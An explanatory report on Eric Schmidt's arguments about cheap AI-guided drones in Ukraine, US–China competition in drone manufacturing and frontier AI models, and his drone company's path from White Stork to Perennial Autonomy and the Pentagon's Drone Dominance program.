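# Eric Schmidt on cheap drones, Ukraine and AI as a military advantage over China

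## Eric Schmidt, and where the United States and China stand in drones and AI

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since spent much of his time on the military uses of artificial intelligence. He chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, founded a think tank that continues its work, and has travelled to Ukraine many times since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. He also owns a company that makes drones for the Ukrainian armed forces. Schmidt argues that cheap drones, built in huge numbers and guided by AI, are changing how armies fight. In a 2025 paper he co-wrote, he also argued that a lead in AI itself could bring military dominance.

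China leads in making drones and their parts, while American companies build the most capable AI models. Strategists disagree about which advantage would matter more in a war. The answer affects whether the United States should invest in factories for drones and motors or in chips and data centres.

### Schmidt's public roles

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners concluded that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and that China could overtake it as the leading AI power within a decade. They called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and for far more federal spending on research. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but asked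 the US government to affirm publicly that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons.

The commission closed that autumn, and Schmidt founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which he chairs. SCSP works mainly on competition with China. Its 2026 report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* is about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

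Schmidt also runs Relativity Space, a rocket maker. His drone business has been called White Stork and Swift Beat and, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), is now called Perennial Autonomy. He sells the kind of cheap drones that he urges governments to buy.

### The weapons and the terms

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers through its onboard camera. Many carry explosives and fly straight into the target, so they can be used only once. In Bateman and Feldstein's *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the technology scholar Steve Feldstein said an FPV drone costs about $400. He also estimated that Ukraine would make 4.5 million front-line drones of all kinds in 2025, up from 2 million the year before.

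An FPV drone normally depends on a radio link to its pilot. Electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio and satellite-navigation signals, can break that link. Some crews now fly drones controlled through a trailing cable, which cannot be jammed. Others add software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last kilometre unaided. Such software is one of the main uses of AI in small drones, but by Feldstein's figures, only about 10,000 of some 2.4 million drones had AI as of 2024. The cheapest locking systems, at around $100, work badly. Better ones cost about $500, roughly doubling the price of the aircraft, which for many missions is more than the extra hits are worth.

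The Shahed is a larger, long-range one-way attack drone designed in Iran. Russia builds its own version and fires it at Ukraine in large numbers. Each costs perhaps $20,000 to $30,000, Feldstein said, while a missile that shoots one down can cost $500,000 or $1 million, which no defender can keep up for long. Interceptor drones, cheap aircraft built to destroy other drones in the air, are meant to bring the defender's cost down to the attacker's.

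Armies once had to choose between firing a lot of inaccurate artillery and firing a few expensive guided weapons, as Schmidt and Gardels discuss in *AI & Drones*, a 2026 interview for the magazine Noema. Cheap drones, satellite navigation and sensors let them use large numbers of accurate weapons, a capability known as "precision mass".

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models run on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, whereas good target-lock software for an FPV drone runs on hardware that costs about as much as a phone. A country can therefore lead in frontier AI or in drones at the front without leading in both. Frontier models are more useful to a military for other work, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems, writing software or sifting intelligence.

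### China's lead in drones and their parts

The headline figures on Chinese drones measure different markets. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, makes about 70% of consumer drones, according to Feldstein. These are camera drones for hobbyists and film-makers, although Ukrainian units relied on them heavily early in the war. Chinese companies hold 80% of the US commercial drone market, according to Drone Industry Insights, a research firm cited in Inbox.lv's *China Catastrophically Outpaced the U.S. in the Drone War*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. China accounted for 89% of world exports in 2024 of drones weighing 25 to 150 kilograms at take-off, according to Euromonitor, a market research company. Those are mostly farm and industrial machines, many times heavier than an FPV drone.

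The three figures are better read as evidence of industrial capacity, since none is a share of military production and all exclude the millions of drones that Ukraine and Russia build for themselves. A country that can make civilian quadcopters by the million already has most of the workers, tooling and suppliers it would need to make armed ones. Datenna's *Civilian Skies Military Ties* (2026) gives an idea of how deep that industrial base is. At one Chinese drone fair in 2026, it counted 251 entries for complete drones, 238 for components and electronics, 128 for flight control, navigation and communication, and 114 for power and propulsion.

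China's dominance in parts may matter more than its dominance in finished aircraft, because its rivals' drones contain Chinese parts too. RUSI (2025), the Royal United Services Institute in London, found that Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are ubiquitous in small drones. A flight controller is the circuit board that keeps the aircraft stable and turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds. China also dominates production of the permanent magnets inside the motors and of the older types of chip that drones use. Inbox.lv's summary describes a Chinese monopoly on drone batteries and motors, and cites experts who think building a replacement industry could take a decade or more.

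The magnets are the hardest part to replace because they must be light, powerful and resistant to heat, and few suppliers make that grade. The drone sector used between 3,000 and 8,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, about 3% of total rare-earth demand, according to figures S&P Global published. A new Western producer would therefore not have to match China's whole output to free drone makers from dependence on it, but it would have to make the right magnets cheaply enough for a $400 drone.

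Beijing has already used this position. RUSI reported that China was limiting or closely scrutinising Ukraine's access to permanent magnets and had restricted exports of germanium, which is used in thermal sensors, while the flow of drone parts to Russia grew. Interceptors often use the same motors as other small drones, so a shortage of magnets would weaken Ukraine's air defence as well as its attacks. RUSI also saw production outside China slowly emerging, but expected material shortages to hold back NATO countries in the near term.

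The price of American drones is better documented than the number produced. US-made quadcopters for the military can cost more than $15,000, at least three times as much as a comparable Chinese drone, according to Inbox.lv. At $15,000 apiece, Ukraine's production for 2025 would have cost about $67 billion; at $400 it would have cost less than $2 billion. The comparison is rough because the aircraft differ, but it suggests why the United States cannot simply order as many drones as Ukraine makes from its present suppliers. Jon Bateman, who worked in the Pentagon a decade ago, said on the Carnegie podcast that officials there were already talking about moving to small, cheap, expendable weapons, but he thought the country was still far from doing it. Feldstein thought the United States remained the leading innovator in high-end drones, the large and expensive kind that it pioneered over Iraq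 and Afghanistan.

### The American lead in AI models

Analysts usually express the AI gap in months. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is normally the time since the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Predicting how long China would need to reach today's American level is a separate question.

In the most explicit recent measurement, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI used a method from school testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals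 the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks and compared them by release date. DeepSeek's model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. It trailed GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the test, by 460 points on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

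The same model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. Much of the disagreement over the gap comes from the choice of benchmarks. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public tests, and CAISI included tests that are not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models, which include many of the leading Chinese ones, trailed closed models by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones.

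Other estimates for 2026 are somewhat lower than eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model released in June with an American one from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cyber skills, which have a more direct military use, the lag was about four months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, regardless of which country they came from. On the same index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

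For general ability, a Chinese lag of roughly four to eight months fits the 2026 evidence better than parity does. Some observers said China had caught up in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a lag of six to eight months. But front-end coding is a narrow skill, and Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models when the British and American government institutes tested it on cyber tasks in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber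 Capabilities* (2026).

The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. These are differences in score and do not convert into months. Two models that score within a few points of each other near the top of a test can perform very differently on harder work.

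The lag may now be growing. Z.ai has missed its November date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

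These delays show how much Chinese models depend on American inputs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. A six-month lag that depends on copying could widen if the copying stopped, and it would shrink if American labs slowed down and Chinese labs did not. The American lead in computing power is more secure. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

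### Schmidt's main texts and ventures, 2021–2026

- **March 2021:** final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence
- **October 2021:** Special Competitive Studies Project
- **November 2021:** *The Age of AI*, a book with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher
- **2023:** "Innovation Power", an essay in Foreign Affairs; White Stork, the drone venture
- **January 2024:** "Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War", Foreign Affairs
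- **August 2024:** "America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future", with Mark Milley, Foreign Affairs
- **November 2024:** *Genesis*, a book with Kissinger and Craig Mundie
- **March 2025:** *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang; Schmidt becomes chief executive of Relativity Space
- **August 2025:** "The Dawn of Automated Warfare", with Greg Grant, Foreign Affairs
- **2026:** *AI & Drones*, the Noema interview; Swift Beat becomes Perennial Autonomy (by August)

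## What Schmidt concluded from visits to Ukraine

Schmidt first visited Ukraine for 36 hours in September 2022, seven months into the full-scale invasion. Civilian technology impressed him most. According to The Star's *Ex-Google CEO says Ukraine proves value of IT in war* (2022), he told reporters that the country had been an effective proving ground for everything from satellite dishes to smartphone apps. He has returned many times. In later essays and talks, his focus moved from consumer technology to drones, then to the networks that connect them, and by September 2026 to factories.

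### From cheap drones to whole systems

In July 2023 Schmidt published an essay in the Wall Street Journal and a longer version, *The Future of War Seen on the Battlefields of Ukraine*, with SCSP. He had first assumed that other countries would fly a few sophisticated drones, as the United States does, and later that Ukraine would use simple ones for surveillance and dropping bombs. "I was completely wrong," he wrote. The drone of choice was the FPV drone, which carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. He thought Ukraine needed 100,000 drones to start with.

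Schmidt still called the conflict an artillery war that was turning into a drone war. Russia was firing 50,000 shells a day and Ukraine roughly a tenth of that, while Western factories could make only half the shells Ukraine needed. Ukraine used drones partly as a substitute for ammunition it did not have.

The essay is less consistent about jamming. Schmidt wrote that Russian jamming made most drones useless and cited a report that Ukraine was losing 5,000 to 10,000 a month, but he also thought FPV drones had proved largely unjammable because their radios hop quickly between frequencies. About six months later, after another visit, he was less optimistic. *Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2024, described Russia's ability to jam and fake the signals between Ukrainian drones and their pilots as a serious threat to the front.

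Schmidt and Will Roper, who used to run weapons buying for the US Air Force, wrote in TIME (2023) that modern warfare "now transforms at startup speeds". The speed of change became a fixed part of Schmidt's case against the Pentagon. He and Mark Milley, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made that case at length in August 2024 in "America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future".

In a May 2025 talk, transcribed as the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, Schmidt described another mistake. He had once advised people simply to build drones that use AI to find and hit a target. He said this was not enough because targets move while the drone is on its way, commanders want to see what they are hitting, and Ukraine's points system for rewarding units requires proof of each kill. All of this requires a radio link that works under jamming, so he now considered radio the first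 priority.

Schmidt's visits to Ukraine are the background to his claim, in the 2026 Noema interview with Gardels, that war is now about "systems" rather than "platforms" such as tanks and ships. At the Milken Institute, he described a Ukrainian system in which a large reconnaissance drone circles for up to 12 hours, finds a target and passes its location to a strike drone. The crew watches the result on video, and programmers then change the software, sometimes the same day. One brigade he visited in 2023 had built its own battle-management software, and ten programmers were enough to support 7,000 soldiers.

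Glide bombs show why Schmidt thinks the whole system matters. Russian jets release these bombs, which weigh a tonne or more, from inside Russian airspace. Ukraine has no good way to shoot them down, partly because they give off no heat for a missile to follow. Schmidt says Ukrainian crews instead learned to hit the Orlan-30 drones that direct the bombs.

Schmidt expects AI to take over more of the planning. At the Milken Institute, he imagined a battle between two sides with a million drones each. He suggested that it would be too complicated for any person to plan, so software trained by trial and reward would have to do it. He thought the unpredictable result might deter both sides from fighting, though he added that this "may be naive". A Pentagon official had told him that so much weaponry overhead could instead make deterrence less stable. There is little evidence for either view yet,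 because nobody has fought such a battle.

### The arithmetic of cheap weapons

Schmidt's best-known comparison, also from the Milken talk, is that a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank. The cost ratio is a thousand to one only if every drone destroys a tank. If each drone has a probability *p* of doing so, an attacker needs 1/*p* drones per tank on average, which cost $5,000/*p*.

| Assumed success rate | Drones per tank | Cost per tank destroyed | Tank price ÷ cost |
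|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $5,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | $50,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | $500,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $5 million | 1 |

A reasonable guess for the success rate is about 10%. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it, which implies a success rate below 20%. Schmidt's argument easily holds at 10%. Even a commander who wants a 90% chance of destroying one particular tank would need only 22 drones, since 0.9²² is about 0.1, and they would cost $110,000.

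That last calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. Jamming makes that assumption false, because a jammer that defeats one drone will probably defeat the next 21 of the same model. This is one reason a unit with thousands of drones can still go a few weeks without a usable one.

A commander choosing a weapon would also compare the drone's price with that of other weapons that could do the job, not only with the price of the tank. By Schmidt's figures from January 2024, a Western 155-millimetre shell cost up to about $6,000 to make. A $400 FPV drone is far cheaper than that, but a $5,000 drone would save at most about $1,000.

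Schmidt took his example of defence from the war with Iran. He told Gardels that even if the defenders of the Strait of Hormuz stop 97% of incoming drones and missiles, the other 3% can still sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal, after which insurers raise their prices and ships go elsewhere. At that rate, an attack of 1,000 drones a day gets 30 through daily, or about 900 a month. If the attacker sends 2,000 a day, the defenders have to stop 98.5% to keep the number at 30. To cut it to three a day out of 1,000, they would have to stop 99.7%.

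The harm 30 drones do depends on what they hit. A country can absorb strikes on fields and warehouses more easily than strikes on power stations. The cost of defense is harder to avoid. At the prices Feldstein gave, 1,000 Shaheds cost $20 million to $30 million, while firing one $500,000 missile at each would cost $500 million. If defenders instead sent two interceptor drones after each Shahed, at an assumed price of $5,000 per interceptor, they would spend $10 million. Cheap interceptors can therefore reverse the cost advantage if they are fast enough to catch the Shaheds.

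Schmidt's other comparison is weaker. He told Gardels that Russia aims to produce 1,000 Shaheds a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in the whole of the previous year. At those rates, Russia would build more Shaheds in 15 hours than Lockheed Martin built interceptors in a year. But Schmidt is comparing a Russian goal with actual American output. More importantly, Patriots are not the main defence against Shaheds. Ukraine needs them for ballistic missiles, the one area in which they are irreplaceable, according to GZERO Media's *The tide is turning in the Russia-Ukraine war*.

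It is fairer to compare Patriots with ballistic missiles, and the result is still alarming. The Milken transcript is garbled here, but it seems to put 11 ballistic missiles in one week's attacks on Kyiv. If the defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, 600 would last about 27 such weeks, and Ukraine is only one of many buyers. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Kyiv* (2026) reported in November that Russian missile production vastly outpaced interceptor production. The shortage Schmidt describes is therefore real, but more cheap drones would do little to fix it.

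### Whether drones are a revolution

Schmidt told Gardels that Ukraine had produced the largest revolution in military affairs in history. The main evidence is the share of casualties caused by drones. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), he and Greg Grant credited Ukrainian drones with 80% of Russian casualties and 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles. In the Noema interview, he put that share of casualties at 96% for March 2026.

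Watling and Reynolds gave a lower estimate for early 2025, with drones accounting for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. There is little doubt that drones now do most of the killing at the front, but the exact shares are less certain because drones, unlike artillery shells, film their own strikes, and Ukrainian units earn points for kills they can prove. If a drone finishes off a vehicle that a mine has already stopped, its crew may get credit for the kill because it has the video.

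The share also partly reflects Ukraine's shortages of conventional weapons and soldiers. Schmidt and Grant wrote that Ukraine had turned to drones largely to make up for them. An army with plenty of shells and aircraft might use drones heavily and still do much more of its killing by other means.

Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the war showed evolution rather than revolution. Tanks suffered heavy losses in the world wars too, and armies kept using them. Attackers in Ukraine broke through where defences were thin and failed where defenders had dug in deeply, much as in 1917. Biddle wrote before FPV drones filled the front, and the casualty figures above weaken part of his case, but the front's slow movement since then supports it. Schmidt, who often compares the front to the First World War himself, wrote in a Financial Times column that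 Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, according to a summary in Charter 97's *Ex-Google Head Voices Future Forecasts After Visit To Ukraine* (2026).

Schmidt concluded that the old weapons have stopped working. "Nobody uses tanks anymore," he said at the Milken Institute, but he then explained that armoured vehicles still made short dashes around dusk, in a ten-minute window when neither ordinary nor thermal cameras see well. In the same talk, he said that a fighter jet with a human in it "makes absolutely no sense", but he also described Russian pilots dropping glide bombs that Ukraine could not stop. In October 2026 he still listed those bombs among Russia's most effective weapons, so crewed aircraft that can release heavy bombs from a safe distance evidently remain useful.

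Drones have changed how soldiers die and how they move, so tactics have changed completely. The claim that this is the largest revolution in history is much harder to support. Gunpowder and nuclear weapons also transformed war, and drones have so far helped both armies stop attacks more than they have helped either to win.

### Robots before people

Schmidt told Gardels that soldiers now go in first, with technology supporting them, and predicted that the next war will reverse that order. In the Financial Times column, he wrote that drones would first fight for control of the air. The winner would then send forward unmanned ground vehicles to take the first fire and widen the zone that robots control. People would enter only after that.

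Schmidt estimated that a Russian soldier in a small assault group has about a one in three chance of being killed by a drone. In his September 2026 column, he wrote that about 80% of Ukrainian losses happen while soldiers are moving between positions, as reported in *Former CEO of Google* (Golovan, 2026), an article for a Greek aviation magazine. Even unarmed robots would therefore save lives by carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

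So far, though, soldiers have been staying at the front longer. In May 2025 Schmidt said that they normally stayed in a forward tunnel for four days. In February 2026 he wrote of soldiers spending up to 40 days without heat, and by September some were staying underground for months. Drones have made it too dangerous to relieve them, and armies still need somebody to hold the ground. In January 2024 he had warned that remote operation would not necessarily reduce casualties, because Russia was sending infantry forward to make the defenders reveal themselves. Robots might eventually do that job too, but they have not yet proved in this war that they can take and hold territory at scale.

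Schmidt also expects human supervision of individual strikes to loosen, an argument that belongs with the weapons his own company makes.

### The warning of September 2026

For much of the war Schmidt praised how quickly small Ukrainian teams could build a weapon, test it at the front and change it within weeks. On 9 September 2026 he wrote in the Washington Post that he had come back from Kyiv more worried than at any time since the first days of the invasion. Russia had always had more factories and people, and he argued that it was now innovating as well.

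Zhuravlov (2026), in *Do Not Leave It Alone with Russia*, a Ukrainian news report, quoted much of the column along with remarks Schmidt had made to NBC. Russia had put cheap jet engines on its Shaheds, which now flew faster than Ukraine's current interceptors. That threatens the cost advantage of interceptor drones, since a $5,000 interceptor is useless if it cannot catch its target. Russia had also built a mesh network, in which drones pass signals to one another. The following month, Schmidt told The Economist that some of these relay drones flew between Belarus and Kyiv. He thought that Rassvet, a Russian satellite network similar to Starlink, was about a year from being ready. The Russian state-owned site InoSMI translated the interview as *"Rassvet" Changes the Rules of the Game* (2026).

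Schmidt describes a Ukrainian commander whose unit had stopped looking for targets because it had already found more than it had drones to hit. Better software for finding targets would not have helped that unit. Schmidt concluded that hundreds of thousands of good drones can do more to change the war than hundreds of brilliant ones. He wants Western countries to treat Ukraine's arms industry as an extension of their own, build weapons jointly and clear supply bottlenecks. He sells drones to Ukraine and would gain from such a policy, but the commander would need more drones whoever made them.

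Schmidt had raised similar alarm before. In January 2024 he wrote that Russia "has caught up in the innovation contest" and could produce or buy about 100,000 drones a month, twice Ukraine's output. In May 2025 he said that he, like most people, had underestimated Russia's ability to organise itself. His proposed remedy changed from new technology and more production in 2024 to a main emphasis on production volume in 2026.

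Other analysts were more hopeful that year. In May, Engelsberg Ideas' *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare* (2026) said Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. In July, RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) argued that the war had turned in Ukraine's favour, citing Russia's troubled war economy and Ukrainian strikes on supply lines into Crimea. GZERO Media's analysis said technological capacity and skilled labour limited Russia's military performance, which is almost the opposite of what Schmidt warned.

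Part of the disagreement is about which parts of the war to look at. Ukraine can be wearing Russia down on the ground and hitting its industry while its own cities become harder to defend from the air. Schmidt and GZERO Media agree on the danger from ballistic missiles. Schmidt's broader claim, that Russia has erased Ukraine's lead in innovation, rests on a few examples, and Ukraine may answer improvements such as jet engines and relay drones within months. Schmidt himself said in 2025 that the war's innovation cycle was three to six weeks.

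### Whether the lessons apply to Taiwan

At the Milken Institute, Schmidt applied these ideas to Taiwan. He doubted that the United States could defend the island with aircraft carriers, because satellites now make them easy to find and nobody has a good defence against hypersonic missiles. He proposed building large numbers of explosive sea drones, like those Ukraine has used in the Black Sea, and placing them where they could stop an invasion. China would need to bring troops and vehicles across about 100 miles of water, partly on roll-on/roll-off ferries, and the drones would sink the ships on the way.

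Using drones against ships is probably the strongest case for applying Ukraine's experience elsewhere, because ships on open water have nowhere to dig in. By November 2023 Ukraine, which had almost no navy, claimed to have destroyed 15 Russian naval vessels and damaged 12, mostly with drones, and had reopened a sea route for grain. The cost also favours the defenders. If one sea drone in 20 sank a ship, stopping 100 ferries would take 2,000 drones on average. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $500 million, far less than one aircraft carrier. China would send escorts, aircraft and jammers, so the success rate could be lower, but the defenders could afford to lose many drones.

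Most of the drones that dominate in Ukraine would be much less useful in a war over Taiwan. The contested strip between the armies in Ukraine was about 10 kilometres wide in 2025, which suits small battery-powered FPV drones, but the Taiwan Strait is about 16 times wider. FPV drones could attack troops who had already landed, but stopping troops at sea takes aircraft or boats with much longer range. Stacie Pettyjohn and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security also stressed the distances in a 2024 study of drones in such a war. American forces would have to bring their weapons across the Pacific, and for that they would still need some of the large ships and aircraft Schmidt considers obsolete.

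Taiwan would also be harder to supply. Schmidt reached the Ukrainian front by train from Poland, and weapons and parts can take the same route. Taiwan is an island, and a Chinese blockade could cut it off from the parts that let Ukrainian workshops redesign a drone every few weeks, many of which come from China. Taiwan would then have to fight largely with what it had stored or could make itself, so much of the production would need to happen before the war. But if new models lose their edge within months, stockpiled drones could be outdated by the time war starts.

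China could also fire cheap long-range drones at Taiwan from the mainland, and it has more capacity to build them than Russia does. Taiwan's air defences would then face the problem of the 30 drones a day that get through. Schmidt thought sea drones could also help break an embargo of Taiwan's fuel, but his own Hormuz example is evidence against this. China might need to hit only a few of the tankers heading for Taiwan to make insurers withdraw, and a fleet of sea drones waiting for an invasion would do little to bring the insurers back.

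## Schmidt's drone company, from White Stork to Perennial Autonomy

When Schmidt warned in January 2024 that Russia was jamming Ukraine's drones, he already owned a company working on the problem. Forbes revealed the company's existence that month. Schmidt had founded it in August 2023 as White Stork, after Ukraine's national bird, and it later became Project Eagle, then Swift Beat, then Perennial Autonomy.

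### From secret start-up to Pentagon supplier

Company filings support the outline of the Forbes story, which UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones* reprints. Swift Beat Holdings, a Delaware firm, changed its name to White Stork Group in September 2023. Its Estonian holding company listed Schmidt as sole beneficial owner. The account of the drone the company was building is less solid because it came from unnamed people, who said it was suited to mass production, found its target by sight and could work without radio or satellite navigation.

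A second Forbes article in 2024, reprinted as UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, reported that the company had changed its name to Project Eagle. Neighbours of Schmidt's family office in Menlo Park, California, had seen people flying small drones from its courtyard, and two sources said the team was testing prototypes with Ukraine's defence ministry. The company had hired at least a dozen people from employers such as Apple, SpaceX and Google. Forbes's sources said Sebastian Thrun and Hendrik Dahlkamp, who had worked together on Google's self-driving cars, were developing the targeting software. Schmidt declined to comment.

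In July 2025, the Ukrainian government officially confirmed that Schmidt was Swift Beat's chief executive when it published the President of Ukraine's *Memorandum Between Ukraine and the U.S. Company Swift Beat, LLC* (2025). By June 2026, Swift Beat was doing business as Perennial Autonomy.

### What the drones do

The company makes at least three types of drone for Ukraine, according to dev.ua's *90% of "shaheeds" in Ukraine are shot down by interceptor drones*, which relays interviews by a Ukrainian business newspaper. Merops is an interceptor that the company developed to stop Shaheds. The Hornet is a medium-range strike drone. *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it carries 5 kilograms of explosive up to 200 kilometres and costs about $5,000. The Bumblebee is a small FPV drone.

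The AI mainly keeps a drone on target when the radio link fails. An FPV drone is most likely to lose its link in the last stretch of its flight, when it is low and close to the enemy's jammers. An interceptor has to find a Shahed in the night sky, and the Ukrainians interviewed thought Schmidt's was especially accurate at this. A representative of one brigade said the company's FPV drones also used AI to detect targets, which goes further than following a target the pilot has picked. The representative also said Russian electronic warfare did not affect their communications.

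### Promises and results

When the memorandum was signed in 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said it would bring Ukraine "hundreds of thousands" of drones that year and more the next. Interceptors were the main component, and several companies were to take part. Zelensky called it "a very serious contract", but a memorandum normally records what the parties intend. Few delivery figures are public, so the promise is poor evidence of how many drones the company has made. Even 300,000 drones would be only about 7% of Feldstein's estimate of Ukraine's front-line production for 2025, although they would matter much more to the country's air defence.

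According to a dev.ua article, the company's interceptors accounted for about 90% of the Shaheds that drones shot down. The article's headline instead gives the share as 90% of all Shaheds shot down. If drones accounted for a fifth of all the Shaheds Ukraine destroyed, for example, the company's share of the total would be 18%. The 90% figure comes from unnamed people and dates from 2025, before Schmidt warned that jet-powered Shaheds could outrun Ukraine's interceptors.

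In June 2026, the company announced a three-year US counter-drone contract worth up to $500 million (UAS Magazine, *Perennial Autonomy awarded $500 million IDIQ contract to deliver counter-drone systems*). The contract is for indefinite delivery and indefinite quantity (IDIQ), so the Pentagon may order much less. The contract also covers Hornet and Bumblebee attack drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The company has already delivered many of its drones to American units. Singsit's *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack* (2026) reported that one of those units, the 2nd Marine Division, spent several days training with the company that summer.

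### The Drone Dominance competition

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is the best public test so far of whether American suppliers can build cheap attack drones without China. The Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, set aside $1.1 billion for orders over four phases. It announces quantities and prices in advance, military operators test the drones in a "Gauntlet", and higher-scoring companies get larger orders. The guaranteed sales are meant to persuade suppliers to build factories. Officials want more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and hope to cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone, according to a Department of War announcement.

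The rules restrict parts from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran and tighten from phase to phase, with some optional requirements later becoming compulsory, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*. Relying on China had already hurt Skydio, the largest American drone maker. In 2024, after Washington approved a sale of attack drones to Taiwan, Beijing cut off battery sales to the company, which had no other supplier, according to The Information's *Startups Gravitate to a New, Pentagon-backed Battery to Bypass China’s Chokehold*.

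Skycutter, a London company, won the first Gauntlet, which began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. It scored 99.3 points, ahead of the Californian company Neros with 87.5 and Napatree with 80.3, according to DroneXL (2026). The Ukrainian company SkyFall designed Skycutter's drone, and the two firms reworked it to remove Chinese parts. A Skycutter representative quoted in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) said SkyFall made 123,000 drones a month. At that rate, SkyFall would need about a week to build the 30,000 drones the Pentagon planned to buy from all 11 winners.

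The winners were supposed to deliver all 22,320 drones ordered within four and a half months, but after more than five, the Pentagon's tracker showed 13,440 delivered. Only three companies had finished. Inside Unmanned Systems blamed a shortage of permitted parts, including motors, batteries, sensors and chips. The tracker showed no deliveries from Perennial Autonomy, which had taken over Napatree's place on the list, though the handover may have complicated the records.

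For the second Gauntlet, each company had to deliver 120 drones with non-Chinese motors and batteries before the trial, a pass-or-fail requirement according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win* reports that most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts failed to produce drones free of Chinese parts. Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* reports that 30 companies dropped out, but some may have failed for other reasons, since entrants also had to pass a flying test.

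Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the 19 remaining companies flew 1,858 sorties at Fort Carson, Colorado. Perennial Autonomy came first in "deep strike" and Neros first in close-quarters battle. Perennial entered the Bumblebee, the same model that Napatree had submitted in the first round. All 11 drones in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, a modest distance for "deep" strike, whereas only 24% had managed 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, according to Terrill (2026) in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. These orders make up more than a third of the roughly 60,000 drones it planned to buy.

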